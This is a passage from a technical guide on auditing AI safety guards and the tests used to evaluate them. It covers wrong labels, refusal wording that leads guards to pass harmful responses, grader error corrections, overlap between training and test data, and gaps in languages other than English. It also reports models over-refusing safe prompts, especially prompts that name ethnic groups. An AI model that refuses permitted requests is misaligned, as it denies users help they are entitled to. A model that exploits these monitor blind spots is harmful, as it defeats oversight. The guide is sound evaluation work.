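| **True errors** | **50 (5.0%)** | **107 (10.7%)** |
| Errors the test counts among the 940 | 47 | 47 |
| Errors the test counts among the 60 | 57 | 0 |
| **Measured errors** | **104 (10.4%)** | **47 (4.7%)** |

The second guard makes more than twice as many mistakes as the first, but its measured error is less than half as high. It gets all 60 stalking requests wrong, yet its measured error on them is zero.

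Reversing the formula for random errors would make the estimate worse here, since it gives a negative error rate for the second guard. This impossible result is a useful warning, because whenever the measured error is lower than the share of wrong labels, more than half of the guard's actual mistakes must be on mislabelled items. The true error also can't exceed the sum of the two figures. With a measured error of 4.7% and 6% of labels wrong, it is between 1.3% and 10.7%, and it reaches 10.7% if the guard has fully learned the labelling flaw.

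Some evidence suggests that models learn the mistakes in real test sets. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) examined ten popular image, text and audio datasets and estimated that at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong on average. Checks by human reviewers suggested that most of the errors were systematic. On the mislabelled images, larger models matched the wrong labels more often than smaller models did, and matched the corrected labels less often.

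Northcutt and colleagues found that correcting the labels did not change the models' overall ranking on the two image collections they studied most closely. But they calculated that modest increases in the share of mislabelled images would reverse the order of some pairs of models. The image classifiers in the study are now old, so its results don't show how strongly a current guard model would learn errors in harm labels.

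### The Helpful and Harmless dataset

Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset (HH-RLHF) shows how correctly labelled training data can still mislead a model. An earlier section described the prompts that Chehbouni and colleagues found in it. They also read the dataset's responses and trained models on them.

#### What the preferred responses contained

For the "harmless" part of the dataset, crowdworkers saw two responses to the same conversation and picked the more harmful one. The other became the preferred response. Chehbouni and colleagues read 400 conversations to develop three categories, then hand-sorted a random 10% of the roughly 42,000 preferred responses (about 4,200).

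| Category | What it covers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | The model declines for safety reasons, or explains the harm and gives advice | 11.8% |
| Unhelpful | The model produces nonsense, repeats the question or fails to understand it | 44.5% |
| Harmful | The model answers the harmful request or expresses harmful opinions about a group | 43.7% |

The authors sorted the conversations themselves, with only one author judging each. When they labelled 400 conversations a second time, κ was 0.50, which means that about 30% changed category, given the proportions in each. The overall shares barely changed, although the second set of published counts adds up to 413 rather than 400. The boundaries between categories are therefore uncertain, but most of the responses would be acceptable only under a very different reading.

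A preferred response can be harmful without being a labelling error. In one conversation, a user who claims to be a detective asks whom he could frame for a murder and suggests a homeless man in custody. One response proposes accusing the man of an earlier killing as well. The other asks whether the user has any homeless friends he could choose instead. Both are harmful, and a crowdworker who considered the first worse correctly answered the question on the screen.

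The label becomes wrong when someone reads "less harmful" as "harmless". Zhu and colleagues did this openly when they split the pairs for their audit. Training can make the same mistake less visibly. Chehbouni and colleagues used a common two-stage recipe. The first stage trains the model to imitate the preferred responses, which treats all of them as good examples. The second stage, direct preference optimisation, makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. The crowdworkers' choices support only this relative comparison.

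To catch this problem, an auditor has to check whether each preferred response is acceptable by itself, as well as whether the preference is correct. This also matters for datasets other than HH-RLHF. Chehbouni and colleagues report that annotators for BeaverTails considered 45% of its preferred responses harmful.

#### What models learned from it

Chehbouni and colleagues trained three older models, GPT-2 large, Pythia 2.8B and OPT 2.7B, because these had not had extensive safety training that could obscure the effect of the data. They trained three versions of each model: one on only the "helpful" part of the dataset, one on the full dataset, and one on a filtered copy that left out prompts containing any of 50 identity terms, such as "Muslim" or "young".

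They tested the models on XSTest, which has 250 safe prompts that superficially resemble harmful ones and 200 unsafe prompts, and generated 25 responses to each prompt.

| Model and training data | Refused safe prompts | Refused unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, helpful only | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| GPT-2, full | 33.7% | 61.2% |
| GPT-2, filtered | 23.2% | 49.2% |
| Pythia, helpful only | 0.1% | 1.4% |
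| Pythia, full | 16.0% | 44.2% |
| Pythia, filtered | 17.2% | 39.3% |
| OPT, helpful only | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| OPT, full | 26.0% | 62.5% |
| OPT, filtered | 21.4% | 59.3% |

Training on the full dataset made every model refuse far more unsafe prompts, but also a substantial share of the safe ones. Some of these refusals were probably failures to answer, since the researchers detected refusals by searching for key phrases such as "I'm sorry". The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of the outputs from GPT-2 trained on the full data, compared with 0.1% for the helpful-only version. When asked how to terminate a contract, Pythia trained on the full data apologised and replied that it didn't understand the question.

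A reply like that counts as a false refusal on a safe prompt but as a success on an unsafe one. The scoring could therefore reward a habit the models picked up from the unhelpful responses, and the table can't separate that habit from a real ability to recognise harm. A different measure suggests some real benefit. On prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the chance that GPT-2 produced any in 25 attempts fell from 54% with helpful-only training to 16% with the full data, according to a separate toxicity classifier.

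False refusals were more common for some demographic groups than for others. Chehbouni and colleagues inserted each of the 50 identity terms into 25 safe XSTest prompts about discrimination. GPT-2 trained on the full data refused 92% of the prompts that mentioned African Americans and 88% of those that mentioned Hispanic people, but only 30% of those with "young" and 20% of those with "older". Terms such as "young" were more common in the helpful part of the dataset, while "Muslim" and "Jewish" were more common in the harmless part. A model could learn from this to refuse prompts that mention certain groups.

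The filtered version tests that explanation. Removing about 4% of the training conversations lowered refusals of safe prompts for almost all the identity terms, with the same starting models and training recipe. This is stronger evidence than the difference in word counts alone. But the filter also removed genuine attacks on these groups, and the models trained on what remained refused fewer unsafe prompts on XSTest. Chehbouni and colleagues say they did not intend the filtered version as an improved dataset. Adding harmless conversations about the same groups would probably be a better remedy, though they did not test this.

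Chehbouni and colleagues ended their audit by examining how other researchers interpret such results. Of 100 prominent papers that cite the dataset's original paper, about half mention a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness. Chehbouni and colleagues argue that researchers too often treat this trade-off as unavoidable when poor data may be responsible. Some conflict is real, since a fully helpful model would explain how to commit a murder. But refusing a safe question because it names an ethnic group makes a model less helpful without preventing harm.

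### Refusal wording in guard data

Guard models can similarly learn a misleading pattern from labels that are each correct. Feng and colleagues counted the labels on responses to harmful prompts in two datasets, WildGuardMix and GR-Train. GR-Train is the training data for GuardReasoner, a family of guard models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict.

| Response to a harmful prompt | WildGuardMix | GR-Train |
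|---|---|---|
| Refusal, labelled unharmful | 10,651 | 19,636 |
| Refusal, labelled harmful | 0 | 114 |
| No refusal, labelled unharmful | 2,294 | 2,833 |
| No refusal, labelled harmful | 8,341 | 20,491 |

All 10,651 refusals in WildGuardMix are labelled "unharmful", as are more than 99% of refusals in GR-Train. Each label may be right. If so, the previous section's methods for finding wrong labels would have nothing to flag. But a guard can fit this data well by recognising refusals, with less need to judge the rest of the response.

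A guard that relies on this pattern can misclassify a harmful response as safe because the response contains refusal wording. Feng and colleagues found that three guards trained on the two audited datasets relied on such wording more than two guards trained on Aegis 2.0 or data derived from it. They note that the 5,200 model-written safe responses in Aegis 2.0 include explanations of harm, offers of other help and changes of subject as well as direct refusals. These examples give a guard more ways to recognise a safe response.

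The comparison is observational, and the guards also differ in their starting models, sizes and training methods. Smaller guards were generally more affected than larger ones from the same family. Isolating the cause would require training the same model on two versions of one dataset that differ only in this labelling pattern. The counts also cover only WildGuardMix and GR-Train, so they don't show how often Aegis 2.0 labels a refusal harmful.

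Ordinary test scores did not reveal the problem. On unmodified responses from WildGuardTest, the three more affected guards had F1 scores of 76–79%, slightly above the 73–74% of the other two. The guards trained on WildGuardMix may have had an advantage because WildGuardTest is its companion dataset.

The pattern can be at least partly reversed. Feng and colleagues disabled a small share of the internal components in seven guards. This cut the relevant failures on WildGuardTest by about 79% on average and barely changed the average F1 score. A developer can do this without retraining the guard, but only after discovering the problem.

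### When a guard also grades the test

Researchers often use guard models as graders. *REACT* (2026), a study of how to steer a model's written reasoning, uses Llama Guard 3, one of the guards that Feng and colleagues found to be affected. The study also reports scores from general-purpose models using two published sets of grading instructions, so readers don't have to rely on the guard alone.

If a guard relies on refusal wording, its grading errors will depend on how the tested model writes. Refusal training makes such wording more common, so some responses may sound more cautious without becoming less harmful. The guard will then grade them as safer when they are not. If the same guard screens responses in the finished product, it will also let through the responses it passed in the test. *Who Judges the Judges?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier audit, *Know Thy Judge*,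 which found that the style of a response can change how often automated judges miss harm.

The algebra from the start of this section can describe a grader too, with separate rates for its two kinds of mistake. Let θ be the true share of unsafe responses, r the share of unsafe responses that the grader catches, and f the share of safe responses that it wrongly flags. Then:

reported unsafe rate = rθ + f(1 − θ)

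θ = (reported unsafe rate − f) / (r − f)

The second line is the Rogan–Gladen correction, a 1978 result that epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language models that grade other models. A developer can estimate r and f from a sample that people have also graded.

The correction fails if refusal training changes r. In this invented example, a model gives 100 unsafe responses out of 1,000 both before and after training, but the grader catches fewer of them afterwards.

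| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe responses | 100 | 100 |
| Unsafe responses the grader catches | 60 | 30 |
| Safe responses it wrongly flags | 18 | 18 |
| Reported unsafe rate | 7.8% | 4.8% |
| Rate corrected with r = 60% and f = 2% | 10.0% | 4.8% |

The developer sees the reported rate fall by more than a third, and the correction makes the apparent improvement larger. Estimating r again for the new model would show that nothing had changed. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) distinguishes calibrating a grader once for all models from calibrating it for each model. It also notes that researchers routinely publish graders' raw scores with no correction or margin of error.

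Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that the correction remains unbiased under some differences between the human-graded sample and the test, while several alternatives do not. This helps when, for example, unsafe responses are more common in one than in the other, but not when the grader's error rates have changed.

#### How good the graders are

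Results vary widely with the task. *Redteaming Leading Arabic LLMs with ASAS* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, an older general-purpose model, caught only about 22% of the unsafe responses in an Arabic test. Yang and colleagues compared seven automated judges on 37,660 responses to Chinese prompts. On disguised requests, no judge had both the highest detection rate and the fewest false alarms, and two kinds of disguise lowered detection for all seven. Replacing one guard with another may therefore leave the same weakness. Several language models produced the initial reference labels, and experts checked only some of them, so the comparison could miss errors that those models share.

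*UniSAFE* (2026), a benchmark for models that both process and generate text and images, reports more favourable results. Safety scores from three automated judges correlated strongly with human ratings across 20 combinations of model and task, and the paper concludes that any one judge could replace the group. This is reasonable for ranking models on that benchmark. But rankings can be right even when every absolute score is too low, and a developer needs the absolute score to decide whether a model is safe enough to release.

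### Regrading a sample

The most direct check is to regrade part of the test with labels that don't share an origin with the guard's. This takes five steps.

1. Use the lineage register to list the guard's training data, labelling models, vendor and guidelines.
2. Choose reviewers who had no part in any of these. A second model can help with the volume, but only if its own data is known to be separate.
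3. Sample the responses that the guard passed separately from those it flagged, because misses can only be among the first group.
4. Hide the guard's verdicts and the identity of the tested model.
5. Estimate the unsafe rate in each group, weight the groups by size, and repeat the process for every model in the comparison.

In the example above, the guard flagged 78 of the untrained model's responses and passed 922. If reviewers regrade all 78 and confirm that 60 are unsafe, then regrade 200 of the 922 at random and find nine more, the estimate is 60 + 922 × 9/200, or about 101 unsafe responses. After training, the guard flags 48 responses and passes 952. If reviewers confirm 30 of the 48 and find 15 unsafe responses in a random 200 of the 952, the estimate is 30 + 952 × 15/200, which is again about 101. The guard flags fewer responses after training, but the estimated number of unsafe responses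 has not fallen.

The margins are wide, though, because nine in 200 is compatible with a true rate of roughly 2% to 8% among the passed responses, which puts the model's overall rate between about 8% and 14%. Lee and colleagues similarly need about 200 human-graded examples to get a 95% interval less than ten percentage points wide, for a grader that accepts 90% of good responses and rejects 70% of bad ones, with 30% of the test's responses graded good. Showing that a small improvement is real would take more examples.

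Several recent papers carry out parts of this check. *Guarding with Judgment* (2026), which presents a guard for prompts that include images, had two reviewers regrade 150 answers without knowing which system had produced them or what the automated judge had decided. *EmbodiSafety* (2026), a benchmark on physical risks for AI systems such as robots, had two experts regrade 400 responses, then calculated how often each automated judge passed responses that the experts had failed. For a safety test, this figure is more useful than overall agreement.

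In both papers, people applied the same grading criteria as the automated judge, so these checks, like the one for *IndicSafe*, could not expose a gap in the criteria. A reviewer looking for a shared flaw should have at least some responses regraded under another organisation's policy and read the disagreements to see whether the grader or the policy is at fault.

Developers can also plant answers whose correct grades they already know. *HandsOnAid* (2026), which evaluates an offline first-aid assistant, used four judges from different companies and excluded Gemini because of its relation to Google's Gemma models. The researchers mixed 45 control answers with the real ones, including six with a deliberately dangerous instruction. All four judges graded every control within the expected range and caught all six dangerous instructions. On the real answers, any two judges gave the same score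 only 53–64% of the time, though their scores were usually within one point. Planted answers can expose a plainly unfit judge, but passing this test does not replace regrading real responses, whose faults are often less obvious.

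## Checking overlap between safety training and safety tests

Even with a perfect judge, a test can mislead if the model has trained on its prompts or close variants of them. The model may then score well only because it has memorized those prompts, while users will mostly send requests it has never seen.

### Degrees of overlap

Overlap ranges from copied prompts to prompts that share nothing but an author, and no single check finds all of it.

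| Overlap | Example | What finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Identical items | One prompt appears in both sets | Comparing texts after removing differences in case, spacing and punctuation |
| Near-duplicates | Two words of a prompt differ | Matching runs of words, or comparing embeddings |
| Rewrites of one seed prompt | A request, and the same request set in a story | Embeddings find some; a record of each item's seed finds all |
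| Random split of one dataset | A developer sets aside 10% of the items as a test | The lineage register |
| Separate items from one author team or taxonomy | A team writes new test prompts under its old guidelines | The lineage register |

Some papers train and test on different parts of BeaverTails, as Campbell and colleagues did with their router, so the overlap is clear without searching for copied items. BeaverTails also has more responses than prompts, so a careless split can put responses to the same prompt in both the training and test sets. Readers of such papers should look for a result on data from another source.

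### Matching words

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words. A reviewer lists every n-gram in the test items and searches for each one in the training data.

In an invented example, a test prompt is "How can I work out where my ex lives from the photos she posts?" and a training prompt is the same except that it ends "from the pictures she shares?" Each has 14 words and therefore five 10-grams. Their first 11 words match, so they share two of the five 10-grams but no 13-gram, and a search for shared runs of 13 words would miss the pair.

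Now suppose the training prompt is "My former partner moved away. Which details in her pictures would reveal her new address?" It asks for the same thing as the test prompt, but the only word they share is "my". An n-gram search would miss it unless it matched single words, and then it would match almost everything.

In *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied a guard that reviews what an AI agent plans to do. They checked for n-gram overlap between the guard's training data and the tasks and tool descriptions in two agent-safety benchmarks, ASB and AgentHarm. Short n-grams overlapped, as expected, but the overlap fell to zero at n = 10 and remained zero at n = 13. They conclude that their results reflect generalisation rather than memorisation.

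The check is good evidence that nobody copied the benchmark text into the training data, but it shows little about rewritten tasks. GPT-5.4 had turned tasks from several collections, including HarmBench and JailbreakBench, a public jailbreak test, into longer tasks for agents. Such rewrites seldom keep ten consecutive words of their source, so the overlap could be zero even if some source tasks closely resembled the test tasks. Any test item shorter than ten words would also pass automatically.

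### Matching meanings

Embeddings, the lists of numbers that an earlier section used to find wrong labels, can catch some rewrites. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here a and b are the embeddings of two texts, a · b is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and ‖a‖ is the length of a. The similarity is 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction. For each test item, the reviewer finds the training item with the highest similarity, called its nearest neighbour.

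*ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) checks for overlap between the training and test data in TS-Bench, a dataset for training and testing guards that inspect each action before an agent takes it. It counts a similarity below 0.9 as no leakage, a stricter threshold than the 1.0 it attributes to earlier work. Almost every test item fell below 0.9. In the closest pairing of a training source with a test source, 1.5% of the test requests reached 0.9 or more, and the highest similarity was 0.92.

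The measured overlap depends on which part of an item the reviewer compares. *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), which presents another guard for agents, reports similarities for the user's request, the descriptions of the agent's tools, and both together. The table gives these similarities for the first 3,000 training examples against two of the paper's tests, *ATBench* and R-Judge.

| Text compared | ATBench: highest similarity | ATBench: items below 0.90 | R-Judge: highest similarity | R-Judge: items below 0.90 |
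|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request | 0.92 | 99.7% | 0.82 | 100% |
| Request and tools | 0.93 | 95.4% | 0.92 | 99.1% |
| Tools | 0.97 | 80.1% | 0.96 | 74.9% |

Reporting only the first row would have missed the overlap in tools. That overlap might be harmless, since tools that do similar jobs naturally have similar descriptions. To test this, Zheng and colleagues removed every training example with a tool above 0.90 similarity to a benchmark tool, then trained a second guard on the remaining 2,814 examples with the same settings.

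Average accuracy over four benchmarks was 79.2% with the full data and 80.9% with the filtered data. Accuracy fell on one benchmark, from 73.8% to 71.4%, and rose on the other three. This experiment is more informative than any similarity figure because it measures how the overlap affects the score. With one training run on each dataset, it can rule out a large effect but can't distinguish a small one from chance.

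High similarity can also be a false alarm. "How can I stop my ex from working out where I live from the photos I post?" would probably score as very similar to the stalking prompt, but it is harmless and needs the opposite label. A reviewer should read the closest pairs and check whether the training item's label would give away the test item's label. Reading a few hundred pairs at different similarities also shows where to set the threshold for that embedding model, since a score of 0.9 can mean different degrees of similarity in different models.

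### Choosing how to split the data

A developer who controls both the training and test sets can prevent much of this overlap when dividing the data. Suppose a team writes 200 seed prompts and has a language model produce five versions of each: the plain request, one placed in a story, one from someone claiming to be a researcher, one in slang and one broken into steps. A random split puts 800 of the 1,000 items in training and 200 in the test.

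About 134 of the 200 seeds will then have versions in both the training and test sets. Nearly every test item will have another version of the same seed in the training data, because the chance that all four other versions are in the test set is about 0.2⁴, or 0.16%.

Suppose a guard correctly labels 95% of prompts whose seed appeared in its training data and 70% of other prompts. It scores about 95% under the random split. If the team instead assigns whole seeds, 160 to training and 40 to the test, it scores about 70%, which is a much better estimate of how it will handle new requests. The random split also hides labelling errors, because all five versions of a mislabelled seed usually get the same wrong label.

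| Split by | What it separates | What the two sides may still share |
|---|---|---|
| Item, at random | Individual items | Seeds, authors, labellers, taxonomy |
| Seed prompt | Versions of one prompt | Authors, labellers, taxonomy |
| Source | Collections by different authors | Labellers, taxonomy, common ancestors |
| Date | Items written after training data was fixed | Authors, taxonomy, old prompts in new wording |

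Training and test data split from one source are less separate than they may seem. Mou and colleagues trained their guard, TS-Guard, on three of ASB's ten domains, such as autonomous driving, and on a separate collection. They tested it on the other seven domains and on two outside benchmarks.

| Test | TS-Guard's accuracy | Best other guard or model | Lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASB, seven new domains | 95.0% | 65.8% | 29 |
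| AgentDojo | 91.7% | 79.7% | 12 |
| AgentHarm | 84.8% | 81.5% | 3 |

TS-Guard had by far its largest lead on ASB, the one source that also supplied training data. The training and test requests were different, but ASB's labels depend on the tool the agent calls, with attack tools counted as unsafe or potentially unsafe and ordinary tools as safe. A guard could learn to recognise ASB's attack tools in three domains and then recognise them in the other seven. The lead may also arise because ASB suits TS-Guard's design. Either way, the outside benchmarks are the safer guide to its performance elsewhere.

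Zheng and colleagues split the data more strictly, by type of risk. They trained a version of StepGuard on only two of eight risk sources, such as hidden instructions in the material an agent reads, and tested it on the other six. It reached 74.9% accuracy, compared with 76.8% for a version trained on all eight and 49.6% for the starting model before this training. So some of what the guard learned carried over to risks it had not been trained on.

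The training data and the test still shared a risk taxonomy. Zheng and colleagues took their risk categories from *ATBench*, which also supplied the test items, and the two papers share authors. The finished StepGuard beat GPT-5.4 by about five points on *ATBench* but trailed it by almost three on each of the two other tests that use complete agent records. The shared taxonomy could explain this pattern, but so could other differences between the tests.

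Zheng and colleagues' most independent check used 100 records from an NVIDIA dataset. They chose the records after training had finished, did not use them to tune the guard, and inspected each one by hand. StepGuard labelled 82% correctly. The small sample gives a margin of error of about eight points either way, but the result does not depend on the process that generated the training data.

### Duplicates inside the tests

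Near-duplicates within a test also distort its score, even if none of them appears in the training data. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) measured duplication in HarmBench and AdvBench, another widely used set of harmful requests, which contains 520 prompts. They counted a prompt as duplicated if its similarity to another prompt in the same set reached a threshold. For comparison, they drew samples of the same sizes from GSM8K, a set of maths word problems.

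At a similarity threshold of 0.95, more than 45% of AdvBench prompts were duplicated, and at 0.99 more than 11% were. At 0.85, about 11% of AdvBench prompts were unique, compared with nearly 94% of the maths sample. HarmBench had much less duplication, at 16% for the 0.85 threshold, compared with 3.5% in its maths sample.

The comparison with GSM8K probably makes the safety sets look somewhat worse than they are, because AdvBench prompts are mostly single-sentence commands with similar openings, while each maths problem is a small story with its own names and objects. But this can't explain the prompts above 0.99, which are almost exact copies. Golchin and Wetter work at Labelbox, a data-labelling company, so they have a commercial interest in dataset quality. However, anyone can repeat the count on the public files.

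Duplicates make a test less precise than its size suggests. If a test has n prompts in groups of m near-copies, and results within a group have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of prompts is:

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If AdvBench's 520 prompts came in groups of five, with a correlation of 0.8 between results within each group, they would provide about as much information as 124 independent prompts. For a measured miss rate of 10%, the 95% margin of error would then be about ±5.3 percentage points, compared with ±2.6 for 520 independent prompts. Repeated requests also count more heavily in the score, so a guard's result can rise or fall by several points depending on how it handles one idea.

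Golchin and Wetter also note that other benchmarks used AdvBench and HarmBench as seed data, and they list JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT among the main ones. A developer who trains on AdvBench and tests on JailbreakBench should therefore check whether the two share seed data before calling the test independent.

### Ten guards on public and new prompts

Instead of searching for overlap, researchers can write new prompts and see whether the score drops. Young (2025) did this in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, testing ten public guard models on 1,445 prompts in 21 categories. Of these, 1,300 came from public collections, including JailbreakBench, two collections of jailbreak prompts and ordinary conversations with an assistant. The other 145 were new.

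Qwen3Guard-8B, from Alibaba, had the best overall accuracy at 85.3%. It scored 91.0% on the public prompts and 33.8% on the new ones, a gap of 57.2 points. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest gap, 6.5 points. Young suggests the large gaps may reflect contamination, meaning that the guards had trained on the public prompts. Young argues that developers should judge guards mainly by how well they generalise.

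The table gives the published results for nine guards. Young's breakdown omits the tenth, a community copy of Llama Guard. The last column is an estimate for harmful prompts alone, calculated from the published accuracies.

| Guard | Public prompts | New prompts | Gap in points | Gap on harmful prompts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 57.2 | about 61 |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 45.6 | about 47 |
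| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 40.6 | about 30 |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | 38.6 | about 26 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 37.9 | about 39 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 27.8 | about 9 |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 26.2 | about 3 |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 9.9 | about 9 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 6.5 | about 2 |

The last column matters because the two sets had different proportions of harmless prompts. The public set had 800 harmful and 500 harmless prompts, and the new set had 135 harmful and 10 harmless. (The rows in one of Young's tables add up to 100 more prompts than its stated total, but the counts by category support these numbers.) A guard that passed every prompt would score 38% on the public set and 7% on the new one, a gap of 32 points.

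The estimate assumes that each guard did as well on the ten new harmless prompts as on harmless prompts overall, so it could be off by a few points. Even so, LlamaGuard-3-8B's gap almost disappears, since it caught about a fifth of the harmful prompts in both sets. Qwen3Guard's gap grows slightly, so the mix of prompts can't explain its drop.

#### Testing the contamination explanation

Contamination could cause a drop like Qwen3Guard's, but the new prompts were also of a different type. Many public prompts are open requests for something harmful, while most of the new ones are framed as business, research or a customer's problem. Across all ten guards, the error rate was 97% on the business prompts and 77% on the research prompts, compared with 9–28% in JailbreakBench's categories.

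The guards also did badly on both public jailbreak collections, making errors on 57% of the prompts in one, which dates from 2022 and 2023, and 55% in the other. If publication alone made prompts easy, these should have been among the easiest. The kind of prompt clearly affects the error rate, whether or not contamination does too.

Some of the new labels are also doubtful. One prompt asks which household chemicals people should never mix, and Young's counts imply that the guards were supposed to refuse it. Another asks for a refund after the deadline because the customer's grandmother has died. A guard that allows either prompt may be correctly following its own policy. The annotators agreed closely on the new prompts (κ = 0.89), but their agreement doesn't show whether a guard should block a safety question.

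With 145 new prompts, the margin of error is about eight points, too small to explain a drop of 57. A more serious problem is that Young wrote the prompts in styles expected to succeed, as the paper acknowledges, so they aren't a fair sample of what users will send. Young did not inspect the guards' training data, and concedes that the gap could come from a different mix of prompts or from overfitting to a style. Young also found that Qwen3Guard's accuracy varied by only one point across seven wordings of its instructions, which fits poorly with memorisation of surface patterns.

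The study therefore shows that good public scores did not carry over to these prompts, but not why. A stronger test would use new prompts that match the public ones in category and style, and have people who don't know which are new rate both sets for difficulty. It should also include a guard whose training ended before the benchmark was published. If that guard's score drops as much as the newer guards' scores, difficulty is the likelier cause. If only the newer guards' scores drop, contamination becomes much more plausible, and researchers can ask the developer about the benchmark and its seeds.

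Ranking guards by generalisation, as Young advises, can also mislead, because a guard that decided by coin toss would show no gap between old and new prompts. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B caught about half of the harmful prompts in each set and wrongly handled about a third of the harmless ones. In 11% of its responses, it answered the prompt instead of labelling it. Accuracy on the new set isn't a good substitute, because a guard that blocked everything would score 93%. Developers need separate miss and false refusal rates for new prompts.

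### Training on known failures

If a test shows that a guard lets stalking requests through, the developer should fix the guard, even though the fix uses information from the test. Protecting people from a known danger matters more than keeping the test independent of the fix. But the developer should not then keep quoting the same test as if it had not informed the fix.

Zheng and colleagues handled this well in one experiment. StepGuard was weak on openly harmful requests in one benchmark, so they added 1,000 examples of harmful intent from another project's data, which avoided training the guard on the test items themselves. Accuracy on that benchmark rose by 8.3 points, and the F1 score on a companion benchmark fell by only 0.2. They presented the experiment as a diagnosis of the weakness and kept the improved guard out of their main results.

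Replacing only the prompts a guard missed would bias the test. Suppose a guard misses 50 of 500 harmful prompts, and the developer trains it on those 50 and replaces them with 50 new ones. The improved guard now misses 8% of new harmful requests. It will probably still catch the 450 old prompts it caught before and miss about four of the 50 replacements. The measured miss rate would then be about 0.8%, a tenth of the true rate, since 450 of the 500 prompts stayed in the test only because the guard had already caught them.

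The developer therefore has to replace the whole test:

1. **Keep two tests from the start.** Engineers can read the failures on a development test. A second, sealed test stays with people who don't train the model, and they report only scores.
2. **Mark what has been used.** If anyone trains on an item or writes training data in response to it, retire the item and every version of its seed.
3. **Replace the scored test.** Draw the new prompts from fresh seeds, preferably by other authors, and include the categories that the old test covered. Check them against the training data before use.
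4. **Run the old and new models on the new test.** The two scores are comparable with each other, whereas a score from the old test and one from the new test are not.
5. **Keep the retired items as a regression test.** They show whether a later change has undone a fix, but they no longer estimate how often the model fails.

How often a developer should replace the sealed test depends on how quickly it leaks into training. LiveBench, a general benchmark that Young cites, updates its questions every month from recent sources. Safety prompts need human judgement on what counts as harmful, so monthly replacement would be expensive, and rushed labels could introduce new errors. A developer can reasonably replace the test whenever its results have led to a change in training.

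Keeping a test secret slows its leak into training data but makes its labels harder to check. Young withheld the detailed attack templates but printed a few sample prompts, which let a reader question the refund and household-chemicals labels. A developer can get a similar check on a sealed test by showing it to an outside auditor, and can publish the items after retiring them.

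## Testing the layers in languages other than English

A sealed test made of new prompts can still miss a serious weakness if all the prompts are in English. Refusal training and guard models both use mostly English data, so both may be weak in the same language. Translating the English test may not reveal this, because the translation has the same omissions as the original.

*The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 publications and found a growing gap between English and other languages. *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) examined 27 safety benchmarks and found that only seven focused on low-resource languages, which have little text or data available.

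### How English labels spread

PolyGuard, a guard model for 17 languages, shows how one English dataset can shape both a guard and its test. Kumar, Jain and colleagues trained it on 1.91 million examples (*PolyGuard*, 2025). About 77% come from machine translation of WildGuardMix, and the rest are real conversations with chatbots. For the English examples, the researchers combined WildGuardMix's labels with harm categories that language models assigned under the MLCommons taxonomy, then copied each label to the translations. A stalking request wrongly marked "safe" in English would also be marked "safe" in the other 16 languages.

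PolyGuard's benchmark is a translation of WildGuardMix's test set, so a harm missing from WildGuardMix is probably missing from the translation too. On this benchmark, PolyGuard reached an F1 score of 87% for harmful requests, compared with 68% for Llama Guard 3. These scores are good evidence of how the models handle translated WildGuardMix prompts, but weak evidence of how they handle requests that only a native speaker would write.

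Kumar and colleagues checked 50 items per language by having three annotators label each English item and its translation. The majority labels for the two versions almost always matched (α = 0.94, on a scale similar to κ), but the annotators agreed with one another much less (α = 0.46). The translations therefore seem to have kept the meaning, although people disagreed about what was harmful. The 0.94 is probably somewhat inflated because the same people judged both versions.

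Translation also can't add harms missing from the English set, such as a slur with no English equivalent or a breach of a local law. Mustafa and Wu describe IndoSafety, an Indonesian benchmark with seven local categories, including regional separatism and misinterpretation of Pancasila, the country's founding philosophy. None of the seven appears in the MLCommons or Llama Guard taxonomies. Another dataset, CultureGuard, uses India's Aadhaar numbers in place of US social security numbers but keeps the Western harm categories.

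The benchmarks often leave out everyday language as well. Mustafa and Wu found that 18 of the 27 made no allowance for dialect or code-switching (mixing languages in one conversation or sentence). Their counts are approximate, since two reviewers gave exactly the same score only 51% of the time.

*Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru, 2026) audited 20 datasets for their coverage of Hausa, Swahili and French. It found no self-harm data in Hausa, and none in Swahili that native speakers had originally written. A developer who relied on these datasets would have no Hausa self-harm examples for refusal training, the guard or the test.

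Researchers found that four Swahili datasets drew on the same pool of tweets under different labels, so training on one and testing on another would not be an independent check.

### What guards and models do in different languages

The table compares F1 scores on the English and non-English parts of two benchmarks, XSafety and MultiJail. Kumar and colleagues had to add harm labels to both, because the benchmarks were designed to test chatbots' answers. These scores use the labels based on Llama Guard's taxonomy.

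| Guard | XSafety: English | XSafety: other languages | MultiJail: English | MultiJail: other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 60.8% | 25.7% | 79.9% | 78.1% |
| MD-Judge | 69.0% | 17.2% | 91.2% | 38.5% |
| DuoGuard | 61.2% | 26.0% | 89.2% | 41.8% |
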